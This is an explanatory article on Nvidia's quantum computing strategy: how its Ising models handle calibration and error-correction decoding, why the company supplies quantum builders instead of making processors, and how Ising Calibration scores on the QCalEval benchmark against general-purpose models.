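# Nvidia's quantum computing strategy and its Ising AI models

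## Why does a quantum computer need ordinary computers to run it?

On 14 April 2026 Nvidia, the American company best known for the graphics processing units (GPUs) that train and run AI models, released Ising, a family of open AI models for people who build quantum computers. Nvidia named the family after a mathematical model in physics that describes how particles, or spins, influence one another. The release consisted of one model for calibration and two variants of a model for decoding, one tuned for speed and the other for accuracy. In the announcement, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "With Ising, AI becomes the control plane ..." (Nvidia, 2026).

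Nvidia doesn't make quantum processors. Its Ising models run on conventional chips alongside other companies' quantum hardware. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia unveils Ising AI models for quantum error correction and calibration* (2026), Sam Stanwyck, Nvidia's director of quantum product, told a press briefing that the company began with calibration and decoding because they are the most immediate obstacles to larger machines. Ordinary computers do both jobs, which are needed because quantum hardware constantly produces errors.

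### Qubits and noise

A bit in an ordinary computer is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can hold a weighted combination of the two, and a group of qubits can hold a weighted combination of every possible string of 0s and 1s. A quantum program adjusts the weights so that wrong answers tend to cancel and right ones reinforce each other. For some problems, such as simulating molecules, physicists expect a quantum computer to need far fewer steps than a conventional one. Measuring a qubit ends the combination and leaves a 0 or 1.

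Engineers make qubits in several ways. Superconducting qubits are small circuits on a very cold chip, controlled by microwave pulses. Trapped-ion and neutral-atom machines hold individual atoms in place and control them largely with lasers. The chip, trap or array that holds the qubits is the quantum processor, or QPU, and it is a small part of the machine. *Quantum Computing* (2019), a report by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, divides every quantum computer into four layers, and only the lowest contains qubits. The second layer converts digital commands into analog pulses and measurements back into bits. In the third, a control processor works out which operations come next, and in the fourth, a conventional host computer handles storage, networks and users.

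Many errors start with the analog pulses. A logic gate in an ordinary chip pulls a slightly wrong voltage back to a clean 0 or 1. A quantum gate doesn't correct its input this way, so a pulse that lasts one percent too long turns the qubit about one percent too far, and the error stays in the computation. Stray fields and signals meant for neighbouring qubits add more errors, and all of this is called noise. The correct pulse settings also change over time, which engineers call drift.

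The best quantum processors make an error roughly once in every thousand operations, and useful applications need one in a trillion or better, according to Nvidia's technical post on the launch. At the current rate, a program of a thousand operations finishes without an error only about 37 percent of the time. Serious applications are much longer; factoring the numbers behind a common form of encryption would take billions of operations. Calibration can lower the hardware's error rate, but nobody expects it to do so by a factor of a billion, so error correction has to provide the remaining improvement.

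### One logical qubit from many physical ones

Ordinary computers guard against errors by keeping copies, but an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, and measuring the qubits directly would destroy the information they hold. Quantum error correction instead measures relations between qubits. For example, checking whether two ordinary bits that should match are equal can reveal a flip without revealing either bit's value. Quantum codes apply this kind of check to groups of noisy hardware qubits, called physical qubits, which jointly carry a protected unit of information called a logical qubit.

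The surface code, one of the most widely studied of these codes, arranges physical qubits on a square grid. A number called the code distance, *d*, describes its size. *Fast and accurate AI-based pre-decoders for surface codes* (Chamberland, Olle and colleagues, 2026), the Nvidia paper behind the decoding models, illustrates the code with a patch of distance 5. The patch has 25 data qubits in five rows of five, with 24 helper qubits (ancillas) among them and along the edges. Each ancilla is connected to its nearest data qubits, four in the interior or two at the border. Half of the ancillas check for bit flips, which swap 0 and 1. The other half check for phase flips, which disturb the relation between the 0 part and the 1 part of a qubit and have no counterpart in ordinary bits. Together, the 49 physical qubits encode one logical qubit.

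In each round, the hardware entangles the helper qubits with their neighbours and then measures the helpers, which yields 24 bits. The bits collected over many rounds are the syndrome. If a single data qubit in the middle of the patch suffers a bit flip, only the two bit-flip checks that touch it change value. If two data qubits that share a check both flip, the flips cancel in that check, so only the checks at the far ends of the pair change. The syndrome therefore shows where a chain of errors ends, but not the path between those ends.

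A decoder is the conventional algorithm that infers from the syndrome which errors occurred. *Machine Learning Approaches to Decoding Topological Quantum Codes* (Lee, Hur and colleagues, 2026) explains that many error patterns have the same effect on the logical qubit, so the decoder only has to identify the right class of patterns. It fails when the real errors and its correction form a chain from one edge of the patch to the opposite edge. No check detects such a chain, and it flips the logical qubit. At distance 5, the shortest such chain passes through five data qubits. If two of the five have flipped, the explanation with the fewest flips is the true one. If three have flipped, the explanation with the fewest flips is that the other two did, and flipping those two completes the chain. A code of odd distance *d* can therefore correct any (*d* − 1)/2 errors, and the logical error rate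 is how often errors get past it.

Helper measurements can also be wrong. If a check changes in one round and changes back in the next, the cause is more likely a bad reading than a bad data qubit, so decoders look at several rounds together, typically about *d*. Their input therefore has two dimensions of space and one of time. Lee and colleagues note that finding the optimal answer is computationally intractable in general, so practical decoders trade some accuracy for speed.

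Enlarging the patch helps only if the physical qubits' error rates are below a threshold of very roughly one percent. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reported a processor that met this condition. Its distance-7 patch, built from 101 qubits, had a logical error rate of 0.143 percent per round, and each increase of two in the distance cut the rate by a factor of 2.14. If that factor held indefinitely, reaching one error in a trillion rounds would take a distance of about 63, or nearly 8,000 physical qubits per logical qubit. Better physical qubits would reduce that number, while rare bursts of correlated errors, which the Google team saw about once an hour in a related test, could increase it. In either case, the conventional computers would have a heavy load, since a distance-63 patch produces almost 4,000 syndrome bits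 per round, compared with 24 for a distance-5 patch.

### The backlog argument

On superconducting hardware, a round of error correction lasts about a microsecond. According to *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026), four layers of two-qubit gates take 120 to 200 nanoseconds of that, and preparing, measuring and resetting the helper qubits takes the rest. Slowing down is a poor option because these qubits keep their state for only 30 to 100 microseconds. The decoder therefore has to process about a million rounds a second for as long as the program runs.

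The control computer can fall behind for long stretches without harm. Many common operations, called Clifford gates, transform errors in a simple and predictable way, so the computer can leave an error in place, record the correction needed and update that record after every gate. But an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate a program made only of Clifford gates, so a useful quantum program needs at least one other kind of gate, usually the T gate, for which corrections can't be postponed in this way. The standard way to perform a T gate uses up a specially prepared extra qubit and ends with a measurement, and the result determines whether the machine must apply a further corrective gate. The program has to wait at this point because the result can't be interpreted until the decoder has processed the syndrome data up to that moment.

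Suppose the decoder is too slow, taking 2 microseconds to decode a round that takes 1 microsecond to measure, and the program reaches a T gate with 100 rounds still undecoded.

1. Clearing the 100 rounds takes 200 microseconds.
2. In those 200 microseconds the hardware measures 200 new rounds, and the next T gate depends on them too.
3. Clearing the 200 rounds takes 400 microseconds, during which 400 more arrive.

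Each wait is twice as long as the one before. The twentieth lasts about 105 seconds and the fiftieth more than 3,500 years. In general, if *f* is the time to decode a round divided by the time to measure it, the wait after *k* successive T gates is proportional to *f*^*k*. Even a decoder that is only ten percent too slow (*f* = 1.1) eventually ruins the computation. With the same starting backlog, the three-hundredth wait exceeds eight years. The physicist Barbara Terhal first made this argument, and proved that such a program takes at least *c* × *f*^*k* time to run, where *c* is a constant.

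A quantum computer can't stop measuring its qubits while the decoder catches up. *Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) explains that the qubits keep picking up errors during the pause, and without regular checks the errors soon exceed what the code can handle. The machine can delay logical operations, but it has to keep running rounds of measurement, and those idle rounds also need decoding. They are the only reason the backlog grows exponentially with the number of gates. Chen and colleagues describe the backlog as growing linearly over time, at the rate data arrives minus the rate it is decoded. The two descriptions agree because each gate takes longer than the last.

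*Parallel window decoding enables scalable fault tolerant quantum computation* (Skoric, Browne and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to avoid the backlog without a faster decoder. The method divides the stream of rounds into overlapping windows and decodes many of them at once on separate processors. In simulations, 16 parallel processes raised decoding speed more than tenfold, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. Each T gate still has to wait roughly the time it takes to decode two windows, so the total delay grows in proportion to the number of gates rather than exponentially. The backlog argument therefore sets a minimum for the *total* conventional computing power attached to a quantum processor, which a buyer can meet with more chips or better ones.

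Delay is separate from throughput. Google's real-time decoder at distance 5 kept pace for up to a million rounds of 1.1 microseconds each, but its answers came 63 microseconds late on average, or about 57 rounds behind the hardware. That delay is fine for a memory experiment, which only stores a logical qubit, but a program full of T gates would incur it repeatedly. The average can also mislead, because, as *TCBP-JOBS* (2026), a decoder paper, points out, a single slow decode holds up every operation that depends on it.

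Slower kinds of qubit give the decoder more time. Lee and colleagues cite a neutral-atom experiment with rounds of 4.45 milliseconds, about 4,000 times longer than Google's, and a trapped-ion experiment with rounds of up to 200 milliseconds. These rounds are long because reading atoms or ions means collecting the light they give off, and many designs also move them between zones for storage, gates and measurement. The qubits can tolerate long rounds because their coherence times, the span over which they hold a quantum state, are one to ten seconds, according to Chen and colleagues. With millisecond rounds, the decoder has a thousand times longer than on a superconducting chip, but the computer is also slower. Chen and colleagues quote an estimate that a neutral-atom machine with millisecond rounds would take about 97 days to factor a 2,048-bit encryption key, and rounds ten times longer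 would stretch that to years. Atom and ion machines may also use denser codes that are harder to decode, which would use up part of the extra time.

### Calibration

Decoding takes microseconds, but calibration, the measuring and resetting of a quantum processor's control settings, takes hours or days. Much of the difficulty lies in the order of the steps. *Physical qubit calibration on a directed acyclic graph* (Kelly, O'Malley and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google does it. One basic experiment finds the pulse length that flips a qubit from 0 to 1. The operator applies pulses of increasing length, plots how often the qubit reads 0, and picks the length at the bottom of the curve. This works only if the pulses have the right frequency. Finding that frequency takes a separate experiment, which requires a working method of reading the qubit. Gates between two qubits are calibrated later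 and depend on all the earlier steps.

Drift makes this chain hard to maintain. If an early setting shifts during a later experiment, the later result is wrong, and so is anything built on it. Starting over each time would take far too long, so the Google team drew the experiments as a graph of dependencies, gave each setting an expiry time based on how fast it usually drifts, and wrote software that rechecks expired settings with as few measurements as possible. If the new points fall on the expected curve, the setting is still good. If they form the same curve shifted sideways, the setting needs recalibration. If they look like noise, something earlier in the chain has probably broken, and the software checks the earlier steps to find it.

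An experienced physicist can make these judgments for a handful of qubits by looking at plots, but Kelly and colleagues considered this unworkable beyond a few dozen. *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019) reported that Google needed about 36 hours to bring up a new Sycamore processor and then four hours a day to keep it calibrated, though both times could improve significantly. Any control signal can interfere with any other, so the National Academies expected calibration work to more than double each time the number of qubits doubled.

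### Control plane and operating system

Huang's sentence borrows two terms from computer engineering. One of them, "control plane", is common in networking. A router's data plane forwards packets, while its control plane works out the routes they should follow. Cloud engineers similarly use the term for the software that starts, stops and configures the machines that run customers' programs. In both cases, the control plane configures and directs the machinery but doesn't do the computation itself. The National Academies apply the same distinction to quantum computers. In their description, the qubits form the data plane, and the electronics and processors that direct them make up the control layers. They place the error-correction algorithm in the control processor.

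An operating system, such as Linux or Windows, divides a computer's processor time, memory and devices among programs, keeps those programs from interfering with one another, and gives them a standard way to request the hardware. In the National Academies' scheme, a conventional operating system runs on the host computer, at the top of the stack.

Nvidia's quantum offering has three parts. CUDA-Q is its open-source software platform for writing programs that use quantum processors and GPUs together. NVQLink is a reference architecture for connecting a quantum processor's control electronics to GPUs and other conventional processors, for tasks that can tolerate delays of tens of microseconds. Nvidia and its research partners describe it in *Platform Architecture for Tight Coupling of High-Performance Computing with Quantum Processors* (2025). Ising is a set of trained models for calibration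 and decoding. Nvidia says the decoding models are up to 2.5 times as fast and three times as accurate as PyMatching, a standard open-source decoder.

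## Why has Nvidia not built a quantum processor?

Nvidia's executives openly say that the company leaves quantum processors to others. "NVIDIA doesn't make quantum computers," Huang told the company's GTC conference in March 2025, according to a transcript in The Singju Post. ARPU's *Nvidia Positions Itself as Key Enabler of Quantum Computing* reported that Tim Costa, then Nvidia's senior director for quantum computing, told Bloomberg much the same. ITPro's *Why does Nvidia have a no-chip quantum strategy?* quotes a video in which Nicholas Harrigan, who markets Nvidia's quantum products, says the company wants to build "a device that will turn those qubits into a useful quantum computer".

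Nvidia usually explains the choice by pointing to precedent. Huang compared it to self-driving cars, where Nvidia works with nearly every company in the field but doesn't build cars. Stanwyck drew the same parallel in The Quantum Insider's *NVIDIA's Quantum Strategy* (2025) and added robots, which Nvidia doesn't build either. These comparisons show that the choice is typical of Nvidia but don't explain why it works this way, though the commercial reasoning isn't hard to reconstruct.

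### Supplying every contender

Nobody knows which kind of qubit will prove most successful. Besides superconducting circuits, trapped ions and neutral atoms, companies are developing qubits from photons (particles of light) and single electrons held in silicon. The skills needed to build one kind don't transfer well to another. A superconducting machine needs a refrigerator that cools a chip to near absolute zero, while a neutral-atom machine needs a vacuum chamber and many precisely aimed lasers. A company that picks the wrong technology has to redevelop most of its hardware.

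Suppose five technologies are equally likely to become the standard. A company that builds one has a 20 percent chance of picking the winner. A company that supplies all five gets some business whichever wins, so on average it does better than the builder if it earns more than a fifth of what the winning builder earns. Development costs also favor supplying, because Nvidia has already designed its GPUs for AI customers and only needs to adapt them.

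This calculation depends on the winner buying its conventional computing from Nvidia. The winner might instead design its own decoding chips or buy them from another company. By remaining a supplier, Nvidia also gives up the chance to own the winning processor design. If one design came to dominate quantum computing as Nvidia's GPUs have dominated AI training, most of the profit could go to its owner.

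Not selling a quantum processor also makes it easier for Nvidia to work with the companies that build them. When Nvidia announced NVQLink in October 2025, it listed 17 quantum processor builders and five control electronics makers as supported. To connect a quantum machine closely to GPUs, its maker has to discuss with Nvidia how the controls work, how fast the machine produces data and where its errors come from. Hardware makers would probably be more guarded about these details if Nvidia sold a rival processor.

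### What Google and IBM gain by building the whole machine

Unlike Nvidia, Google and IBM design superconducting processors and also develop the error-correction methods and control software for them. Google, for example, produced the calibration software, the distance-7 patch and the real-time decoder described in the previous section.

One advantage is that engineers can fix a problem found in decoding by changing the chip. On earlier Google processors, cosmic rays and other radiation disrupted large groups of qubits about every ten seconds. A decoder can do little about these bursts, because it relies on errors being scattered and mostly independent. Google's engineers changed the thickness of the superconducting films in each qubit, which made it harder for the disturbance from an impact to spread through the circuit, and on the company's 2024 processor the bursts happened only about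 once an hour.

In 2024, IBM researchers published an error-correcting code that stores 12 logical qubits in 288 physical ones, and estimated that the surface code would need nearly 3,000 for similar protection. But IBM's code requires each qubit to connect to six others, some of them far away on the chip, whereas a surface-code qubit connects only to its four nearest neighbours. IBM could choose such a code because it also makes the chips, and it has since built an experimental processor, Loon, with the longer connections. Nvidia can write a decoder for the code, but it can't add those connections to a chip it doesn't make.

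Integration ties Google and IBM to their choice of qubit, though Google has hedged a little by investing in QuEra, a neutral-atom company. Both can still use Nvidia's equipment. In November 2024, Nvidia announced that Google was simulating the physics of its processors on up to 1,024 Nvidia GPUs. Two years later, Nvidia and IBM announced plans to connect Nvidia's DGX B200 systems to IBM's quantum computers. The integrated builders are therefore potential customers too, although they depend on Nvidia less than a start-up without a decoding team does.

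### From simulated qubits to CUDA-Q

Nvidia's quantum business began with simulating quantum processors. A conventional computer can simulate a small quantum processor exactly by storing a weight for every possible string of 0s and 1s. Simulating *n* qubits requires 2^*n* weights, each a complex number that takes 16 bytes at standard precision. Thirty qubits need about 17 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a single large GPU. Each additional qubit doubles the requirement, so fifty would need about 18 million gigabytes.

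GPUs suit this job because the calculations for each quantum gate can run in parallel. To simulate a gate on one qubit, the computer updates the list by pairing the strings that differ only in that qubit and multiplying each pair of weights by the same two-by-two matrix. With 30 qubits there are more than 500 million pairs. None depends on any other, so a GPU can work on thousands of them at once.

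Nvidia announced cuQuantum, a set of software libraries for such simulations, in April 2021. In a 2022 post, it argued that scientists would want to move parts of their existing supercomputer programs to a simulated quantum processor first and a real one later, and that they would need a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular machine. That July, Nvidia announced QODA, a platform for writing one program for both simulated and real quantum hardware. It renamed the platform CUDA Quantum and made it open source in March 2023, and later shortened the name to CUDA-Q.

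A 2024 experiment shows how Nvidia's software and GPUs work with another company's quantum processor. According to Nvidia, Infleqtion, an American maker of neutral-atom quantum computers, used CUDA-Q to simulate a materials-science calculation on logical qubits, including the effects of noise, on GPUs. Infleqtion then ran the calculation on its Sqale processor, encoding two logical qubits in four physical ones. A code that small can detect an error but can't identify the affected qubit, so researchers discard the affected runs instead of correcting them. Even so, the logical qubits had lower error rates than bare physical qubits across a range of inputs.

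The calculation was small enough to simulate in full, so the quantum processor wasn't needed for the answer. Nvidia is well placed because researchers preparing for quantum computers need conventional ones now, and will keep needing them to design and check experiments even if useful quantum computers arrive late.

### Huang's changing forecasts

On 7 January 2025, during the CES trade show in Las Vegas, Huang told financial analysts that 15 years would be an early estimate for "very useful" quantum computers and 30 a late one. He thought many people would believe 20. His remark drove down the shares of quantum companies. IonQ, which makes trapped-ion machines, lost about 40 percent of its market value in its worst day on record, according to David Prior's *IonQ (NYSE: IONQ) Lands Nvidia Partnership* (2026). Shares in Rigetti and D-Wave fell by more than a third.

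Alan Baratz, D-Wave's chief executive, objected that businesses were already using his company's machines. D-Wave is best known for quantum annealers, special-purpose devices that search for good solutions to optimisation problems. Most long-range forecasts are about general-purpose, error-corrected computers, so the two men were partly arguing about what counts as a useful quantum computer.

Huang returned to the subject on 20 March 2025, at the first Quantum Day at GTC in San Jose, to which he had invited executives from across the industry, including IonQ's executive chair, Peter Chapman. He joked that it was the first event in history at which a chief executive asked his guests to explain why he was wrong. He said that Nvidia had taken more than 20 years to build its own hardware and software business, so a wait of that length hadn't seemed discouraging to him. He was apologizing for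 the forecast's effect more than withdrawing it, and he didn't give a new date.

By June he was more optimistic. He told a conference in Paris that quantum computing was reaching an inflection point and that the machines would be able to help with some interesting problems in the coming years. Taken literally, this is compatible with his January estimate, since a computer can solve an interesting problem long before it is "very useful", but his emphasis had clearly changed.

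The change may have been salesmanship, because Nvidia had more quantum products to promote by then. But its strategy never depended on when useful quantum computers would arrive. If they are 20 years away, Nvidia can sell simulation and research systems in the meantime and has avoided two decades of spending on quantum hardware. If they are five years away, their builders will soon need fast decoders and calibration software. A company that makes only quantum processors has no other business to rely on during a long wait, which is why one sentence from Huang could reduce IonQ's value so much.

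### The Boston research centre

At the same conference in March 2025, Nvidia announced the NVIDIA Accelerated Quantum Research Center, or NVAQC, in Boston. The center is meant to put other companies' quantum hardware next to a supercomputer and work on error correction, device control and programs that use both. Nvidia specified a supercomputer with 576 of its Blackwell GPUs, or eight of its 72-GPU GB200 NVL72 racks. Their combined GPU memory, a little over 100 terabytes, could hold the full list of weights for about 42 qubits, so the supercomputer can't simply replace a large quantum processor.

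The trapped-ion company Quantinuum was a founding collaborator in Nvidia's quantum research centre, Hall (2025) reported in *Quantinuum joins NVIDIA's Accelerated Quantum Research Center as founding collaborator*. Other early partners included QuEra, the control-electronics maker Quantum Machines, and researchers at Harvard and MIT. In its own release, Quantinuum (2025) said it expected the centre to begin operating later that year.

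Quantum hardware has been slower to arrive. On 23 September 2026, IonQ announced that its Superion 256 would be the first quantum processor installed at the centre. Prior gives the planned installation date as 2027, about two years after the centre was due to open.

IonQ (2026) introduced the Superion 256 on 8 September, when the company had trapped its first ions in a prototype and was taking orders for delivery in 2027. The machine is designed to hold 256 qubits and to control them with electronics built into the chip, whereas most ion machines use lasers. If this works, it will remove much of the bulky optical equipment and should make larger processors easier to manufacture. eWeek's *IonQ Superion 256 Brings 256-Qubit Quantum Hardware to the Data Center* cautioned that IonQ had not published error rates, computing results, or power and cooling figures for the complete system. Outsiders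 therefore can't yet judge the performance of the machine promised to Nvidia's centre.

Infleqtion's plans are less definite. EconoTimes' *Infleqtion Plans to Link Sqale Quantum System to Nvidia Supercomputer* reported on 1 December 2026 that the company intends to install a Sqale system at the centre and connect it to the GPUs through NVQLink. Infleqtion says it would be the centre's first neutral-atom machine. The article gives no installation date for this system, but gives 2027 for two others, at Britain's National Quantum Computing Centre and a technology park in Illinois.

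In September Infleqtion reported that Sqale had entangled 30 logical qubits made from 80 physical ones. That is fewer than three physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with 49 in the distance-5 surface-code patch. The lower ratio is little evidence of quality, because a code that uses few physical qubits can still let many errors through.

Both machines would give researchers real syndrome data and real drift, which simulations can only approximate. They probably won't provide the most demanding test of speed, because ion and atom machines run rounds of error correction slowly. A GPU connection that keeps up with Sqale could still be far too slow for a processor like Google's.

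### Can an investor be a neutral supplier?

Nvidia also owns small stakes in the companies it supplies. Within a week in September 2025, its venture-capital arm, NVentures, joined funding rounds for three makers of quantum processors.

| Company | Type of qubit | The round NVentures joined |
|---|---|---|
| Quantinuum | Trapped ions | $600 million, at a valuation of $10 billion before the new money |
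| QuEra | Neutral atoms | An extension of a $230 million round |
| PsiQuantum | Photons | $1 billion, at a valuation of $7 billion |

The companies announced the size of the rounds but not how much of each came from Nvidia.

These holdings complicate Nvidia's claim to serve everyone alike. IonQ and Quantinuum both sell trapped-ion computers, often to the same kinds of customer, and Nvidia now gains if Quantinuum does well. Nvidia also controls things both companies want, including its engineers' time, early access to new hardware and space in the Boston centre. A supplier could favour one partner by fixing that partner's problems first, without refusing to help another. A company that shares details of its noise and control systems with Nvidia is also sharing them with a part-owner of its competitor.

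But these investments are small compared with Nvidia's sales. Its revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2025 was $57 billion, or more than $600 million a day. Even if NVentures had supplied all the money in Quantinuum's round, which it didn't, the investment would have equaled about a day of Nvidia's sales and bought less than 6 percent of the company. Nvidia would have little reason to drive away the other builders to protect a stake that small if quantum computing ever becomes a large market for GPUs. The investments also cover three types of qubit, so they look more like a way to stay close to the whole field than a bet on one design.

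Nvidia's choice of partners in Boston is also decent evidence that its investments don't determine which companies it works with. The first machine due there comes from IonQ, a direct competitor of Quantinuum, and the first neutral-atom machine is to come from Infleqtion, a direct competitor of QuEra. Neither IonQ nor Infleqtion was among the three companies that NVentures backed that September. However, both installations are still plans, and Prior notes that the financial value of IonQ's arrangement is undisclosed.

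Nvidia is much less neutral about the conventional computing hardware used alongside the quantum processor. It can be indifferent between ions, atoms and superconducting circuits as long as each of them needs GPUs, so it is probably not an impartial judge of whether a hardware maker needs any. On 22 September 2026, the day before it announced the placement in Boston, IonQ reported a real-time decoder that runs continuously on a single conventional CPU. In tests on benchmark circuits simulating up to 408 logical qubits, the decoder added as little as 0.02 percent to the running time.

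## How does Ising Calibration read a quantum processor's measurements, and how well?

Physicists usually judge a calibration experiment by looking at a graph of its results. Labs store the raw measurements in many formats, depending on the type of qubit and the control software. *QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the Nvidia-led paper behind Ising Calibration, argues that plots are the one form all these results share. A program that can read plots could therefore work with many kinds of machine.

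The shape of a plot can also reveal more than a numerical summary. Northwestern University's *Northwestern and Fermilab Quantum Data Helps Build a New AI Benchmark* describes how researchers at an underground site at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, scan superconducting qubits for sudden changes in nearby electric charge. Each scan produces a pattern of wavy stripes, and a charge jump breaks and shifts the stripes. A person can spot the break at a glance, but averaging the whole scan would blur it.

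Lab software usually analyses such data by curve fitting. A programmer chooses a formula that the data should follow, such as a wave that fades over time, and the computer adjusts its settings until the curve is as close as possible to the measured points. It then reports those settings, including the wave's frequency, and a score for how closely the curve matches. This is fast and precise when the formula is right, but a wrong formula leads to what Cao and colleagues call failing silently, where the computer still returns its best fit, often with plausible numbers and no error message.

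### Following one oscillation

The Ramsey experiment, a standard calibration step, checks whether the control pulses have the same frequency as the qubit. A first pulse puts the qubit into an equal combination of 0 and 1. After a short delay, a second pulse converts any mismatch that has built up into a higher or lower chance of reading 1. The lab repeats this many times at each of many delay lengths and plots the chance of reading 1 against the delay.

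If the pulses are 0.7 megahertz off, the curve rises and falls about once every 1.4 microseconds and fades as the qubit loses its quantum state. The software fits a fading wave to the curve, reads off its frequency and shifts the pulses' frequency by that amount. The plot doesn't show whether the pulses' frequency was too high or too low, so labs often add a known offset.

If the qubit switches between two slightly different frequencies, perhaps because a nearby charge keeps hopping between two positions, the plot contains two waves. They reinforce each other at some delays and cancel at others, so the oscillation swells and shrinks, which is called beating. The software will still fit a single fading wave, even though that is the wrong formula for this plot.

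Cao and colleagues include a plot like this in their tests. The fit gave a frequency of 0.703 megahertz and a coherence time of 15.7 microseconds, but neither number was reliable. The correct diagnosis was beating, so the lab should have left the pulses unchanged and investigated, for example with a longer scan that could separate the two frequencies. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general-purpose model in the main test, classified the fit as unreliable when asked about it. But in answer to other questions, it reported both numbers and labelled the experiment a success. Software acting on that label would have changed the pulse frequency by the wrong amount and moved on to the next experiment.

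Such software is usually called an agent. It chooses an experiment, runs it through the lab's control system, interprets the result and decides what to do next. Some of the same researchers had already built one, called k-agents, in which language models directed the calibration. They describe interpreting plots as a key bottleneck for such systems. Ising Calibration is meant to interpret those plots. It is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text.

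The agent also needs a way to operate the equipment. According to Nvidia's software page, the current version of Ising Calibration doesn't support tool calling, the standard way for a model to issue commands to other programs. Nvidia supplies a template for an agent that handles the commands. Partners have also connected the model to their control software through coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code, according to Nvidia's technical post from April. This lets another AI model run the experiments while Ising Calibration interprets the plots.

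### Training on imitation plots

Nvidia built the first version on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model's Chinese origin could be a problem for some government customers. It has 35 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its mixture-of-experts design divides much of the network into specialised parts and sends each piece of input through only a few of them, so only about 3 billion parameters are active at a time. This makes the model fairly cheap to run.

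To adapt the model, Nvidia needed thousands of plots with known answers, including many kinds of failure. Its researchers studied real plots from partner labs and wrote simulators that imitated them. The simulators generated each plot from chosen settings, so the researchers knew the true frequency and decay rate and what had gone wrong. A much larger Qwen model then rewrote this information as the kind of answer an expert might give.

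Nvidia trained the model on the resulting set of about 72,500 questions and answers in two phases. The first phase used 23,800 of them, with labelled example plots in the prompt alongside the new one. The second used 48,700, and the model answered without examples. Nvidia left the image-processing part of the network unchanged, so the training affected how the model interprets visual features rather than how it detects them.

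The researchers chose this order after trying five training recipes on a smaller Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. They suspect that a model trained first on single plots learns to answer without using the examples, and that later training doesn't undo this.

### The QCalEval benchmark

There was no standard test for this kind of work, so Nvidia and its partners made one, called QCalEval. It has 243 samples, each with one or more plots, from 22 families of experiments. Simulations produced 186 and real hardware produced 57. Simulated plots can fill gaps in the real data. For example, clean results without a charge jump were rare in the Fermilab scans.

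Superconducting qubits account for 198 of the samples, neutral atoms for 30, and an experimental design that holds electrons on liquid helium for the other 15. The benchmark has no trapped-ion or photonic experiments, so it provides no direct evidence about how well Ising reads plots from those machines.

Cao and colleagues tested 18 models on six questions about each sample. In the main test, the prompt explained the experiment in words but gave no example plots, a setting known as zero-shot. These are the scores out of 100 for Ising, Gemini and the Qwen model that Nvidia started from:

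| Task | Ising Calibration 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the plot | 87.8 | 88.5 | 86.8 |
| Classify the outcome in one of four broad categories | 67.1 | 57.2 | 39.9 |
| Explain the result and the next step | 64.7 | 61.1 | 45.7 |
| Judge whether a fitted curve is reliable | 90.5 | 84.4 | 52.7 |
| Extract physical parameters | 62.5 | 71.5 | 57.8 |
| Diagnose the result | 75.3 | 71.2 | 50.6 |
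| **Mean** | **74.7** | **72.3** | **55.5** |

The original Qwen model could already describe the plots almost as well as Ising. It was much worse at working out what they meant, which is where Nvidia's training helped most. Overall, the training raised the mean score by 19 points.

Ising's lead over Gemini is much less impressive. On diagnosis, the task closest to what an agent needs, Ising got 183 of 243 samples right and Gemini got 173, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, a model that matches Gemini and runs on a lab's own equipment is useful, especially for companies that don't want to send their processor data to Google.

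Nvidia claims more on its product page, where it says Ising "outperforms all other models" on the six tests. Ising had the highest average score, but it came first on only three of the six. Six general-purpose models beat it at extracting parameters, the numbers an agent would use to correct the machine. A lab can limit the effect of this weakness by getting those numbers from ordinary curve fitting and using Ising to check the fit.

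Two of the competing models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded the written explanations and part of the descriptions. They had helped write the reference answers too, by expanding short notes from human experts, who then checked the cases where the two models disagreed and a sample of the rest. If this biased the scores, it probably favoured GPT and Gemini, not Ising. Software scored the other four tasks against fixed answers.

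### Familiar experiments

Ising's training gave it a larger advantage. Nvidia trained the released model on all 22 of the experiment families in the test. It kept the test images out of the training set, but its simulators imitated the same partners' plots, and the training questions followed the benchmark's templates. The general-purpose models had only the written explanations in the prompt.

This is no problem for a lab that runs those 22 kinds of experiment, since it wants a model that knows them. But the headline score is weak evidence of how Ising would handle a kind of experiment it wasn't trained on. The trials with the smaller Qwen model give a rough idea, because the researchers trained it on nine families of experiment and tested it on others. The training order that Nvidia later used for Ising raised the smaller model's mean score by 8.6 points, while the released Ising model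 gained 19.2. On diagnosis, the gains were 4.8 and 24.7 points. The comparison is loose because the models and test samples differed, but it suggests that much of Ising's improvement depends on having trained on the kinds of experiment in the test.

### Adding examples to the prompt

A working lab can supplement written explanations by putting some of its old plots, whose outcomes it knows, in the prompt. AI researchers call this in-context learning because the model uses the examples without any change to its parameters.

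QCalEval tests this on 236 of its samples. For the diagnosis task, the prompt contains one labelled plot for each possible result in that family of experiments, such as a success, a missing signal or a scan that is too short. The new plot follows. The examples helped the leading general-purpose models enormously, but Ising did much worse with them:

| Model | Diagnosis score without examples | With examples |
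|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2 | 89.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.5 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.1 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3 | 81.4 |
| Ising Calibration 1 | 75.3 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 50.6 | 33.9 |

With examples in the prompt, Gemini diagnosed 212 of the 236 samples correctly and Ising only 100. Ising inherited this weakness from Qwen. All five Qwen3.5 models that Cao and colleagues tested, including one with 397 billion parameters, got worse at diagnosis when given a full set of examples.

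In another test with five possible answers per experiment, the Qwen model that Nvidia started from scored 46.6 with one example but only 19.6 with five, about the score expected from guessing. Gemini rose from 44.4 with no examples to 84.7 with five. The researchers doubt that the number of images explains Qwen's drop. The first phase of Ising's training should have helped, since it consisted entirely of prompts with examples. Ising beat Qwen by 8.5 points on diagnosis but was slightly worse at the other two tasks in this test.

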